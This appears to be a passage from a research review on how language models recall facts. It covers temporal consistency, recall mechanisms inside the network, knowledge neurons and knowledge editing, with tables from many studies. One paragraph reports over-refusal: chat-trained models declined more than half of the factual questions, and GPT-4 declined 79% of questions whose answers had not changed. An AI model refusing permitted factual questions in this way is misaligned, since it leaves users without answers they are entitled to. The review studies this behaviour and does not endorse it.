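For a four-year presidency, a distance of 3 means at least ten years before the president took office or after they left. People who know roughly when someone was president rarely make such mistakes. Still, the errors were far from random. Only 9% were at a distance of 3 or more, compared with about 44% if they had been spread evenly over the wrong years, which extended to a distance of 5.

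Changing the precision of the date also affected the results. If someone was president throughout 2011, they were also president in March 2011 and on 15 March 2011. Yet when one of the five best models won every comparison at one level of precision, it failed to do so at another in 38% of cases on average. In chat format, the figure was 32%. A single lost comparison counts as a failure here too, so a model that failed may still have won other comparisons.

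TimeStress also can't show which name a model would give when asked who held an office, because it only compares the probability of the same name across periods. "Barack Obama" can be more probable for 2011 than for 1998 even if another name is even more probable for 2011. To answer correctly, the model must give the right name a higher probability than any other name for that year.

### Which year does a model assume?

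Someone who asks "Who is the president?" expects today's answer, but a model's training text ends earlier. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding out which year a model treats as the present.

One way to estimate a model's assumed current year uses verb tense. Researchers gave models the opening "In 2019 there", with many different years in place of 2019, and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". They took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the model's assumed current year. Across 13 base models, that year was on average within 10 months of the end of the training data. The second way is to ask the model for the current year in several wordings.

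The two years are close to each other in chat models, but they respond differently to new information. The researchers put a sentence such as "The current year is 2041" in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, and tried 351 years from 1900 to 2250:

| Model | Stated the given year | Used tense to match it |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 31% |
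| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53% |

A model can state the date it has been given while still choosing tenses that reflect the end of its training data. Researchers found that models link a year to a tense much as they recall a fact, but found no consistent mechanism behind the year a model states. Editing a model's weights could change either the year it stated or the year its tense implied, but the same edit never changed both.

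This may affect "who is" questions, since they use the present tense and require factual recall. If a system prompt gives the year as 2012, a model might say it is 2012 and still name a president from the 2020s. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test how the given year affects such answers.

They did test recent facts without giving a year. They chose 18 changing facts, including the most recent US president and UK prime minister, and asked about each in three wordings. They counted an answer as current if it was correct in 2023, when the training data of the OLMo 2 models ended:

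| Type of answer | Base models | Chat-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 4% | 25% |
| Correct earlier | 81% | about 16% |
| Invented | 15% | 5% |
| Refused | 0% | 54% |

The 16% is what remains after the other categories. The base models mostly gave outdated answers, even though their training data covered the period of the newer facts. One likely reason is that people have had more time to write about older facts. In OLMo 2's training data, the most common year in phrases such as "In 2008" was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second.

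The chat-trained models refused more than half of the questions. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) found that GPT-4 also refused often. It declined to answer 95% of questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, but also 79% of those whose answers had not.

The three wordings in van Adrichem and colleagues' test are not always equivalent either. "Who most recently won the US presidential election?" and "Who is the most recently inaugurated President of the United States?" can have different answers in the weeks between an election and the inauguration. The results cover only two small sizes of OLMo 2, and the paper doesn't report how often the three wordings received the same answer.

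### How a year changes the answer inside the model

Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. In 2025, Park and colleagues identified some that are particularly important for recalling time-specific facts, and called them temporal heads. This finding does not explain how a year leads the model to one answer over another.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studies this process in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The prompts use TempLAMA facts in the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", so changing only the year can change the correct answer from Real Madrid to Juventus.

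They first blocked attention to the year from different parts of the sentence and found that the model uses the year at two points. The correct answer became less probable when they blocked attention from the subject's name in the early to middle layers, and when they blocked it from the final word, where the model predicts the answer, in the middle and later layers.

The year can affect the answer through the subject's name. When the model processes "Ronaldo", it combines the name with the year that came before it. To test this, Niwa and colleagues took the internal state at the end of the name in the 2010 sentence and put it into the 2020 sentence. Real Madrid's score rose, Juventus's fell, and the scores for other years' answers hardly changed. A general signal for 2010, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of this effect, so most of it was specific to the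 person in the question.

The final word also takes information directly from the year through attention, and the feed-forward networks at the final word turn it into a preference for a club. When the researchers copied only the information from the year from one sentence to the other, it closed 37 to 49% of the gap between the two answers' scores. Almost all of this effect disappeared when they kept those feed-forward networks from responding.

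The two effects are roughly additive, and both usually contribute to the answer. The route through the subject accounted for 64 to 75% of their combined effect for offices but only 20 to 46% for sports teams, so wording may affect the two relations differently.

The position of the year is one example. Attention only brings in information from earlier tokens, so the model's representation of "Ronaldo" can't include a year that comes after it. Moving the year to the end should therefore prevent the model from combining the year with the subject at the subject's tokens, and harm answers about offices more than answers about teams. Wallat and colleagues' results partly fit this prediction. All six of their models did better with the year at the front, but the gains were small and the questions were not mainly about offices. Niwa and colleagues did not test the order, because a sentence that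 ends with the missing club has no natural place for the year after the name.

Their study also includes only facts for which a model correctly gave different answers for at least two different years. It explains how a year can lead a model to the right club, but not why a model sometimes fails to use the year or makes up an answer.

### How much inconsistency remains once the date is stated?

When Wallat and colleagues added a year to the start of 1,000 undated questions, the average accuracy of Command R+, Gemma 2 and GPT-4 rose from 26% to 40%. Some of this gain comes from making the question clear, but the year may also help the model recall the event.

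But some of the inconsistency is real, because it remains even when the question includes a date. When the date was reworded as a relative one with the same meaning, the six models lost between 28% and 50% of their correct answers. Even the best model in TimeStress sometimes preferred a date far outside the correct period. Both tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so these errors may be less common in newer ones.

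It is hard to judge how much answers still change between ordinary paraphrases, such as "played for" and "was a player at", when the date is held fixed. Wallat and colleagues mostly changed the date expression, and Ammar Khodja and colleagues had four wordings written for each fact but used only one. Comparing answers to all four wordings for the same date would measure this variation.

A good test would also check that answers change when they should. Researchers could ask who was prime minister in each year of one person's term and in the years on either side, using several wordings for each year. The answer should stay the same across wordings and throughout the term, then change when the next prime minister takes over. A model that ignores the date would keep giving the same name after the handover, while one that switches between familiar names would change its answer during the term.

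## How does a model get from a name and a relation to an answer?

A token's internal state is a list of numbers, to which each layer of a language model adds two updates: one from attention, which draws on earlier tokens, and one from the feed-forward network, or MLP, which uses that token's state alone. If x is the state, a the attention update and m the MLP update, then for layer ℓ:

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

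Researchers can therefore remove one update, or block attention between two tokens, and see how the answer changes. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) did this with GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). It used only prompts that the model completed correctly, about 1,200 per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", completed with "Apple".

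### Three steps of recall

Their account has three steps:

1. In the early layers, MLPs add many of the subject's attributes to the state of its last token, "Music".
2. Attention brings information about the relation to the final token, "by".
3. In the upper layers, attention at the final token extracts the attribute that fits the relation from the state at "Music".

To test the first step, they converted the state at the subject's last token into scores for words and took the top 50. They measured what share of these, ignoring common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose to nearly 50% in the later layers, compared with 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's tokens before the first layer. Removing the MLP updates from ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 cut the share by about 88%, while removing the attention updates cut it by less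 than 30%.

The added words are related to the subject but not always true of it. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

For the second step, researchers stopped the final token from attending to the words outside the subject, over several layers at a time. The probability of the right answer fell by 35 to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, with the greatest effect in later layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final token before information about the subject.

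Evidence for the third step, extraction, comes from the attention updates at the final token. For 68% of the prompts in GPT-2, at least one of these updates promoted the eventual answer above every other word. This share fell to about 30% when the final token could not attend to the subject, and to about 32% when it could not attend to the other words. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so attention was not simply copying the most prominent word. Replacing the subject's state with one from an earlier layer reduced this share by up to half, which shows that extraction also depended on the first step.

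Since attention only reads backwards in these models, "Beats Music is owned by" and "Beats Music belongs to" produce exactly the same state at "Music" in every layer. If a model answers one correctly and the other incorrectly, the difference must arise in the second or third step. A wording that puts the relation first, such as "The owner of Beats Music is", can also affect the first step. (BERT reads in both directions, so this argument doesn't apply to its ParaRel results.)

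We can still only infer where a failure under a particular wording begins. Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers and did not compare wordings that worked with wordings that failed.

### What newer models add

*Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the attention test with prompts in English and other languages. Blocking attention to the subject or the relation impaired the answers most in layers 10 to 20, and the pattern was very similar in both groups. The roles of attention and MLPs seem to vary more between models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLPs matter most in GPT-type models, but early attention contributes more in models based on Qwen.

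The third step involves MLPs as well as attention. Geva and colleagues found that an MLP update at the final token favoured the answer for 31% of GPT-2's prompts. MLPs also promote the answers in the promote-then-suppress mechanism that Yan and Jia found. For questions with dates, Niwa and colleagues found that the relation changes how much individual attention heads read from the subject's last token. Removing the contributions of the heads most sensitive to the relation harmed correct answers. Different wordings of a relation might activate these heads to different degrees, but the study did not test this.

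Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, revised the account of the first step. They looked for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject before Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B can answer correctly. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first froze the state of Merkel's name by copying it from one layer into all later layers. The model could still answer "German" when they froze the state after layer 9.

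They then tried to skip as many of the earlier layers as possible. In each skipped layer, they replaced the state of Merkel's name with the one from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. The model still answered "German" when they jumped first to layer 4 and then to layer 8, but not when their first jump was to layer 5.

For most of the facts tested, the model needed several non-adjacent layers. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that would also suffice, usually a longer one that reached deeper into the model. So the attributes do not come from one particular layer. But the model doesn't use these alternatives when nobody intervenes, so they don't explain why one wording works and another fails.

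*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a more theoretical account, in which the facts are stored somewhere else. Small models trained on artificial facts learned to store all of a subject's attributes together in its initial list of numbers, and the MLP learned only to select the one that matched the relation. When the researchers replaced all the facts with new ones and set the subjects' numbers to match, the same MLP still selected many of the right answers without retraining. When they kept the subjects' numbers fixed at random values during training, the model had to store the facts in its attention and MLP weights. These results show that a transformer can recall facts in either way, but not how much a large model relies on each.

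### How a model puts a name together

When a tokenizer splits the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", the model has to combine these pieces before it can add his attributes.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, swapped internal states between pairs of inputs to study how models combine the pieces of an English word. In Llama 2 7B, nearly all of this happens in one early layer. Attention passes a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the MLP combines the signal with the last piece's own state. They found the same two stages in twelve models, spread over 1 to 5 layers or 5 to 10, depending on how the model represents token order.

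*From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes the result as an inner lexicon, a stock of whole words that the model recognises from their tokens. The researchers could usually recover the whole word from the state of its last token after 3 to 5 layers. They never could for 23% of multi-token words, so the lexicon seems to have gaps. It probably includes some names too, because *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that, in the early layers, the last token of a name such as "Neil Young" loses information about the individual tokens, as the last token of a long word does.

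This suggests two ways a name could cause a wrong answer. The model may have no entry for a rare name and may instead use whatever it associates with the pieces of the name. It may have an entry for an alias, but one that leads to fewer of the entity's attributes than the canonical name does.

There is direct evidence for the first. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) examined which words OLMo 3 7B was ready to produce after a name. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which the researchers trace to Henry Sobel, a Brazilian rabbi. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top result was the beginning of "whistleblower", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for work on whistleblowing. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the words included "machining" and "manufacturing", because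 CNC also stands for computerised numerical control.

Rohweder and colleagues call this reference competition, and suggest that the last few tokens of a name largely determine which entity the model represents. If those tokens lead to the wrong entity, the error could be very stable across wordings of a question, because the model would start with the wrong entity every time. This would help explain consistent wrong answers about obscure people, but the researchers give only examples and did not reword the questions.

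The evidence on aliases is less direct. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) tested whether a model's internal states for different mentions of one entity cluster together, apart from those of other entities. In five models, scores similar to precision and recall ranged from 0.66 to 0.9, so the models group many, but not all, mentions of an entity together. This agrees with RedirectQA's finding that mentions of an entity under other names seem to help a model answer under a given alias.

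This account may also explain why models did better with long names than with initialisms in RedirectQA, since a long name such as "Kevin James Kiermaier" can end with the same tokens as the canonical name. But none of these studies checked whether the aliases that led to wrong answers were the ones whose tokens the model had failed to combine.

Busigin and Pinter trained a classifier to tell from a model's early layers whether the model has successfully combined the pieces of a word. Given one success and one failure, the classifier ranks them correctly 94 to 97% of the time. If it also works for names, researchers could use it to check whether a model successfully combines the pieces of the aliases in RedirectQA. They could also replace the state at the end of "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" with the state at the end of "Pelé". If this corrected the answer, the problem would lie in how the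 model processes the name, not in the later steps.

### Relations as linear maps

The third step turns the subject's state into an answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that a simple formula can often predict the result. Let s be the state of the subject's last token in a middle layer, and F(s) the final state from which the model produces its answer. For a given relation, they used the approximation:

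F(s) ≈ βWs + b

W is a matrix that describes how a small change in the subject's state changes the final state. The researchers averaged it over eight example subjects. The vector b is the same for every subject, and β is a scaling factor that corrects for W underestimating the change. For the relation "plays the instrument", the same W and b should lead from Miles Davis to "trumpet" and from Cat Stevens to "guitar".

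When β is 1, the formula equals the average of F(sᵢ) + Wᵢ(s − sᵢ) over the examples, where sᵢ is the state of example i and Wᵢ is its matrix. The first term is the final state for the example, and the second adjusts it for the difference between the new subject and the example. If the adjustment is too weak, the formula gives nearly the same answer for every subject, much as models favour default answers when they don't recognise the subject.

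Hernandez and colleagues tested the approximation on new subjects and measured its faithfulness, which is the share of subjects for which it gives the same first token as the full model. They covered 47 relations, including some from grammar and common sense, and used only examples that the model had answered correctly. In GPT-J, faithfulness was over 60% for almost half of the relations. It was below 6% for the chief executives of companies, although GPT-J named 69 of them correctly. The relations with the lowest faithfulness were mostly those whose answers are names of people or companies.

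Rohweder and colleagues found a similar spread in OLMo 3 7B, a newer model. They compared the formula with the model's own answers, whether or not these were right:

| Relation | Average subjects per answer | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete to sport | 63.6 | 95% |
| Person to native language | 30.6 | 92% |
| Country to capital | 1.0 | 88% |
| Person to occupation | 26.5 | 71% |
| Company to headquarters | 4.1 | 54% |
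| Star to constellation | 11.7 | 47% |
| Country to currency | 1.3 | 40% |
| Person to father | 1.0 | 7% |
| Company to chief executive | 1.0 | 5% |

Capitals, fathers and chief executives all have about one subject per answer, yet they are at opposite ends of the range. Being one-to-one therefore doesn't make a relation easy to decode in this way. (The figure for capitals comes from fewer than ten test items, so it is imprecise.)

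Rohweder and colleagues suggest that the subject matters more than the relation. They estimated what the model was ready to output after "[name] is known for" and checked how highly this estimate ranked the model's answer to the actual question. Across 28 relations, the ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, although the method used no information about the relation. The model mentioned the right country 96% of the time when writing freely about a city, but mentioned the father 11% of the time when writing about a person.

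This might also explain some of the differences in paraphrase consistency between relations. If a name readily evokes an attribute, the exact wording may matter less. None of these studies compared faithfulness with pairwise agreement, so this is only a hypothesis. The correlation also varied from 0.43 to 0.74 across seven models, and adding a line break before the name raised it from 0.34 to 0.66 in Qwen3 8B. Within a single relation, the method predicted poorly which facts would fit the formula, with a median correlation of 0.24.

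Faithfulness is also flawed because it compares only first tokens. A model that begins its answer with "University" gets credit for any university whose name starts that way, and OLMo 3 began its answer with that word for 54 of 91 people. Two relations about the years in which presidents were born or elected first scored 100% because the model's and the formula's answers both began with a space. After Rohweder and colleagues corrected this, the scores fell to 74% and 79%.

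### Does the formula survive a change of wording?

Hernandez and colleagues used their formula to look for facts that a model fails to state. They wrote 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, before asking for the capital. GPT-J gave the right answer only 2% of the time, though it had learned all the facts. But when they applied the formula to the last mention of the subject, the right answer ranked first 54% of the time and in the top three 71%.

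This shows that a prompt can change the answer while the correct fact remains available in the subject's state. Ordinary paraphrases might sometimes cause errors in the same way. However, repeating a falsehood makes the model more likely to copy it, and most paraphrases don't do that.

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of rewording a question, but their questions were about properties of sentences instead of facts about entities. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B which language a sentence was in, or whether it was true, and trained a linear classifier to predict the model's answer from the sentence alone. Asking the language question in Italian lowered the classifier's score by about 7 points for Llama, while other languages made little difference. Changing the answer options from "True" and "False" to "Yes" and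 "No" or "Valid" and "Invalid" had little effect for Llama but a substantial one for Gemma, especially in the early layers.

The classifier predicts the model's answer to each version of the question separately. It can do well on two versions even if the model answers them differently, so these results don't measure paraphrase consistency. They suggest that a low faithfulness score is weak evidence against linear structure. The classifier found linear structure for language and tense in Llama where the method of Hernandez and colleagues did not, though the classifier was trained on thousands of sentences and their method used eight examples.

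### How often must the subject and answer appear together?

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo, Smith and colleagues linked the formula to the training text. They counted how often the subjects and objects of about 25 relations appeared together, and tested three models, two of them at eight stages of training.

Their main measure was causality. They used the formula in reverse to work out how to change Miles Davis's state so that the model should say he played the guitar, then made the change and checked whether it did. They treated a relation as almost perfectly linear if such edits worked more than 90% of the time. This consistently happened once its subjects and objects had appeared together often enough on average:

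| Model | Average joint appearances |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J 6B | about 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | about 4,000 |

The thresholds held whether a relation reached them early or late in training. Causality correlated more strongly with joint appearances of the subject and object (0.82) than with appearances of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) alone. Three models are too few to tell whether larger models generally need fewer appearances.

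These figures are averages for whole relations, so they don't show that a model needs to see a particular fact 1,000 times to learn it, or that its answers become consistent across wordings at that point. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average, and the edits worked in just 44% of cases. Yet OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given five solved examples, so models can recall facts without this linear structure.

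Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link with frequency in OLMo 3 7B. Faithfulness correlated at 0.46 with how often the subject and object appeared together and at 0.57 with how often the object appeared, but at only 0.14 with how often the subject appeared. They used a different measure of linearity and counted whole documents, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. With 28 relations, a correlation of 0.46 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.7.

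Comparing relations can't show what happens as entities within one relation become less popular, but a small test by Rohweder and colleagues suggests that the formula works less well for them. They chose 22 countries for which OLMo 3 correctly named both the capital and the largest city. The formula reproduced the capital for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset but only 5 of the 13 they had added, which appear less often in text. For Ivory Coast and Morocco, it gave Paris. Whatever makes the formula fail for rarer countries did not prevent the model from recalling their capitals.

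## Is a fact stored once, or separately for each wording?

If a model answers Edinburgh to one wording of the question of where Anne Redpath died and London to another, it may have learned the fact but sometimes fail to retrieve it. It may instead have learned a separate association for each wording, one right and the other wrong.

At one extreme, a model has a single record of each fact, and every wording and every name for the subject leads to it. At the other, it has only links between particular strings of words and particular answers, so "Redpath died in" and "Redpath passed away in" are as independent as two different facts. Consistent answers can't show which is closer to the truth, because a model with ten separate but correct associations would give ten matching answers. But the two extremes make different predictions about other tests:

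| Test | One record | Separate associations |
|---|---|---|
| Find the neurons that matter under each wording | The same neurons every time | Different neurons |
| Disable the neurons found under one wording | Every wording fails | Only that wording fails |
| Change the answer under one name | Aliases give the new answer | Aliases keep the old answer |
| Count the entity's mentions under other names | More mentions help | More mentions make no difference |

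In RedirectQA's frequency analysis, models did better under an alias when the entity had more mentions under its other names. This counts against the view that a fact is stored entirely separately for each wording.

A model could also store a fact once but retrieve it by different routes for different wordings. Disabling neurons on one route would then disrupt the answer to one wording and leave the others intact, as it would if each wording had its own stored association. This possibility makes most of the evidence harder to interpret.

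### How researchers find knowledge neurons

Each MLP consists of thousands of units called neurons. In 2021, Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed that an MLP works like a memory with keys and values. A neuron's key responds to a pattern in the text, and its value changes the probabilities of possible next words.

In 2022, Dai and colleagues went further and claimed that a fact depends on a handful of these neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. To find them, they gave each neuron an attribution score. They set its activation to zero, raised it in small steps to its normal value w̄, and measured how quickly the probability P of the right answer changed at each step:

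attribution = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

P′ is the rate at which P changes with the neuron's activation, and α runs from 0 (off) to 1 (normal). Since only one neuron changes, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much P would fall if the neuron were off. If a model gives Ottawa a probability of 60% as Canada's capital, but only 45% with a certain neuron off, that neuron scores 0.15.

A single prompt can give many neurons high scores, so the method then compares prompts. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe a version that keeps a neuron if its score is at least 20% of the highest score under at least 70% of the prompts. They then raise or lower the 70% requirement in steps of 5 percentage points until two to five neurons remain.

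When Dai and colleagues switched off the neurons they had found, the right answer became less probable and other words were largely unaffected, which suggests that the neurons matter for the fact. But a search that relaxes its requirement until it has a few neurons will usually find some, so their small number is little evidence of how compactly a model stores a fact. The experiment also does not show that the same neurons matter equally under every wording.

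### Do different wordings use the same neurons?

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, looked for knowledge neurons separately under each wording. They used 27,610 facts from 36 ParaRel relations and three models: GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. If N₁ to Nₖ are the sets of neurons for a fact's k wordings, the strict version of their overlap score is:

strict overlap = |N₁ ∩ … ∩ Nₖ| / |N₁ ∪ … ∪ Nₖ|

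This is the number of neurons in all the sets divided by the number in at least one. The attribution method may miss a neuron under some wordings, so they relaxed the score to count any neuron that appears in more than one set:

relaxed overlap = (neurons in two or more sets) / |N₁ ∪ … ∪ Nₖ|

Suppose three wordings give the sets {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E, F}, which have six distinct members. Only A is in all three sets, so the strict overlap is 1 out of 6, or 17%. A and B are each in at least two sets, so the relaxed overlap is 2 out of 6, or 33%.

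Chen and colleagues classed a fact as inconsistent knowledge if its relaxed overlap was below 10%. (The term "unstable" is clearer here, because the score concerns neurons, not answers.) They applied three attribution methods and also tried Otsu's method, which chooses the threshold automatically:

| Model | Unstable by each method, 10% threshold | Unstable by all three, 10% threshold | Unstable by all three, automatic threshold |
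|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44–47% | 42% | 53% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60–61% | 55% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82–85% | 77% | 70% |

The automatic threshold was about 15% for GPT-2, 17% for Llama 2 and 8% for Llama 3. Neither threshold marks a natural boundary. Otsu's method divides any set of scores into two groups that are as distinct as possible, even if the scores form one continuous range. The paper also reports a highly significant difference in overlap between stable and unstable facts, but it had used overlap to sort the facts into those groups, so a difference was inevitable.

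The averages are more informative than the 77%. In Llama 3, the relaxed overlap averaged about 3% for unstable facts and only 16 to 19% for stable ones, so even the stable facts were far from having one fixed set of neurons.

Noise in the attribution scores could explain part of this. Suppose a fact depends on four neurons that the method finds every time, and each wording also adds six neurons of its own, some by mistake and some because they help with the phrasing. With two wordings, the overlap is 4 out of 16, or 25%. With ten wordings, it is 4 out of 64, or 6%, and the fact counts as unstable even though its four main neurons never changed. Since some ParaRel relations have many more wordings than others, the number of wordings could affect how a fact is classed. (The relaxed score also has an opposite bias, because more wordings give a neuron more chances to appear twice.)

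The agreement between the three methods doesn't rule out such errors, because all three are variants of the same technique and may share its weaknesses. For Llama 3, all three classed 77% of facts as unstable, more than the roughly 59% expected if their results were independent.

The technique can miss neurons that back each other up. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the right answer, switching off only one changes nothing, so both score close to zero. Hochman and colleagues found this kind of redundancy among layers.

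Chen and colleagues suggest that facts a model has learned well may be more stable. Their two examples would fit this. The neurons for the position of Suleiman I, a shah of Persia, were similar under two wordings, while those for the position of the German politician Christoph Ahlhaus were not. But the study did not compare neuron overlap with entity popularity, or with how often the model gave the same answer to different wordings.

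### What happens when researchers erase the neurons?

To test whether the neurons matter, Chen and colleagues set the corresponding MLP weights to zero and asked the questions again. They tried three choices of neurons: those found under one wording, those found under any wording, and those with high and steady scores across wordings. For the third choice, they ranked neurons by 0.7 times the average score minus 0.3 times its standard deviation. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B:

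| Neurons erased | Type of fact | Original wording fails | Other wordings fail | Unrelated answers change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one wording | Stable | 28% | 30% | 17% |
| From one wording | Unstable | 34% | 4% | 10% |
| From any wording | Stable | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| From any wording | Unstable | 36% | 40% | 50% |
| Steady across wordings | Stable | 30% | 33% | 20% |
| Steady across wordings | Unstable | 34% | 30% | 12% |

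The first two rows are the main evidence for separate neurons. When the researchers erased the neurons identified with one wording, the effect carried over to other wordings for stable facts (a score of 0.30) but hardly at all for unstable ones (0.04). GPT-2 showed the same contrast, with 47% for stable facts and 9% for unstable ones.

However, the erasure mostly failed even with the wording used to identify the neurons. Llama 3 still answered correctly for 72% of stable facts and 66% of unstable ones, so it could usually give the right answer without those neurons.

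The result for unstable facts also shows how little neuron overlap may have to do with paraphrase consistency. A failure rate of 4% means that Llama 3 was right under 96% of the other wordings. Its answers to these questions were therefore very consistent, although the wordings shared few of their highest-scoring neurons. (The paper doesn't make clear whether the score includes wordings that the model got wrong before the erasure. If it leaves them out, the model may have been less consistent than this.)

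Erasing the neurons from every wording made more of the other wordings fail, but also damaged the model. Half of the answers to unrelated questions changed when the erased facts were unstable, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 105%. With that much damage, failures under other wordings are weak evidence that the researchers found everywhere the model stored the fact.

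The last row is harder to reconcile with separate storage. When Chen and colleagues chose neurons with steady scores, 30% of the other wordings failed for unstable facts, almost as high a rate as under the original wording, and perplexity rose by only 9%. So even these facts seem to depend on some neurons that several wordings share. The shared neurons don't always have the highest scores under a single wording.

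In their own account, Query Localization, Chen and colleagues propose that knowledge neurons are tied to the wording of a question rather than to the fact, and that attention selects which of them to use. When they weakened the strongest attention scores, activations fell clearly in the neurons for the wording being asked but changed little in those for other wordings.

This fits the three-step account of recall, in which wording after the subject's name can affect only the later steps. The neurons might then differ between wordings because those later steps differ, even if the model uses the same information about the subject.

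### Do the neurons hold facts at all?

Niu and colleagues applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, they found only two neurons, one with high scores for "this" and "that" and one with high scores for "these" and "those".

The plural of "this" is not a fact about the world in the way the capital of Canada is. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs hold patterns of word use rather than knowledge. They also found that changing the activations of knowledge neurons shifted probabilities but had only a limited effect on which answer ranked first, and that the neurons partly reflected how often words occur together.

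A model could use the same kind of neuron for both grammar and facts, so the finding doesn't prove that MLPs contain no facts. But it does mean that tracing an answer to a few neurons is not by itself evidence of a stored fact. It could also explain the low overlap between wordings. "Beats Music is owned by" and "The owner of Beats Music is" differ in grammar, and the neurons that help a model handle the grammar of each will receive high scores alongside any that carry information about the company.

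Another objection is that getting a new answer by changing the weights where researchers located a fact doesn't prove that they found the right place. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that the places where causal tracing locates a fact are a poor guide to where an edit will work.

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, show that changing different parts of a model can produce the same new answer. ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the weights of a single MLP layer. In one test on GPT2-XL, an open model from 2019, it produced the new answer for all 120 facts. The researchers also got the new answer for 98% of these facts without changing any weights, by shifting the output of attention in layers 15 to 40. Shifting the output of the MLPs in the same layers worked for only 3%.

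They also compared each part's contribution before and after successful edits. Attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer, even when the edit had changed MLP weights in earlier layers. Attention may just be passing on what the altered MLPs produce. In any case, the original fact need not have been stored where an edit works or where its effect appears.

### What do internal representations show?

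In their 2021 paper on ParaRel, Elazar and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of the sentences. Sentences that used the same template were close together, even when they were about different subjects. If the representations mainly reflected the fact, sentences about the same subject should have been close together instead, even when worded differently.

This is weaker evidence for separate associations than it first appears, because the representations barely predicted whether the model's answers would be consistent. If separate representations caused the inconsistency, the model should have answered clearly more consistently about facts whose wordings had more similar representations.

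An example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a model represents each sentence by two numbers, one for the wording and one for the subject. Changing the wording moves the first number by 10, and changing the subject moves the second by 3. Two sentences that differ only in subject are then 3 apart, while two that differ only in wording are 10 apart, so sentences group by wording. But if the model uses only the second number to choose its answer, changing the wording doesn't change the answer.

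Information about the wording also helps a model predict a word that fits the sentence. The grouping therefore shows that the representations contain a lot of information about phrasing, but not that the model stores each fact separately for each phrasing. The models tested were BERT and others of its generation, and current models may differ.

### Does an edit under one name reach an alias?

Researchers can test storage more directly by editing a fact under one name and asking the model about it under another. Cohen and colleagues included such a test in RippleEdits, a 2023 dataset for checking the consequences of an edit. For example, if an edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling, the model should name the same sibling when asked about Prince Roger Nelson.

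Cao and colleagues ran this test on 120 edits from the part of RippleEdits that covers widely known entities. They also tested ordinary rewordings with 120 edits from another dataset, CounterFact. The methods they compared include ROME and four others:

- **MEMIT** spreads the change over several MLP layers.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on the new statement.
- **IKE** leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt, along with worked examples.
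- **MEGA**, their own method, shifts the model's activations while it runs.

| Model | Method | CounterFact: edit works | CounterFact: rewordings | RippleEdits: edit works | RippleEdits: aliases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | ROME | 100% | 80% | 96% | 53% |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 81% | 45% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT2-XL | Fine-tuning | 97% | 9% | 30% | 25% |
| GPT2-XL | IKE | 99% | 70% | 96% | 1% |
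| GPT2-XL | MEGA | 99% | 93% | 80% | 64% |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 100% | 81% | 99% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 100% | 83% | 98% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B | Fine-tuning | 45% | 43% | 48% | 24% |
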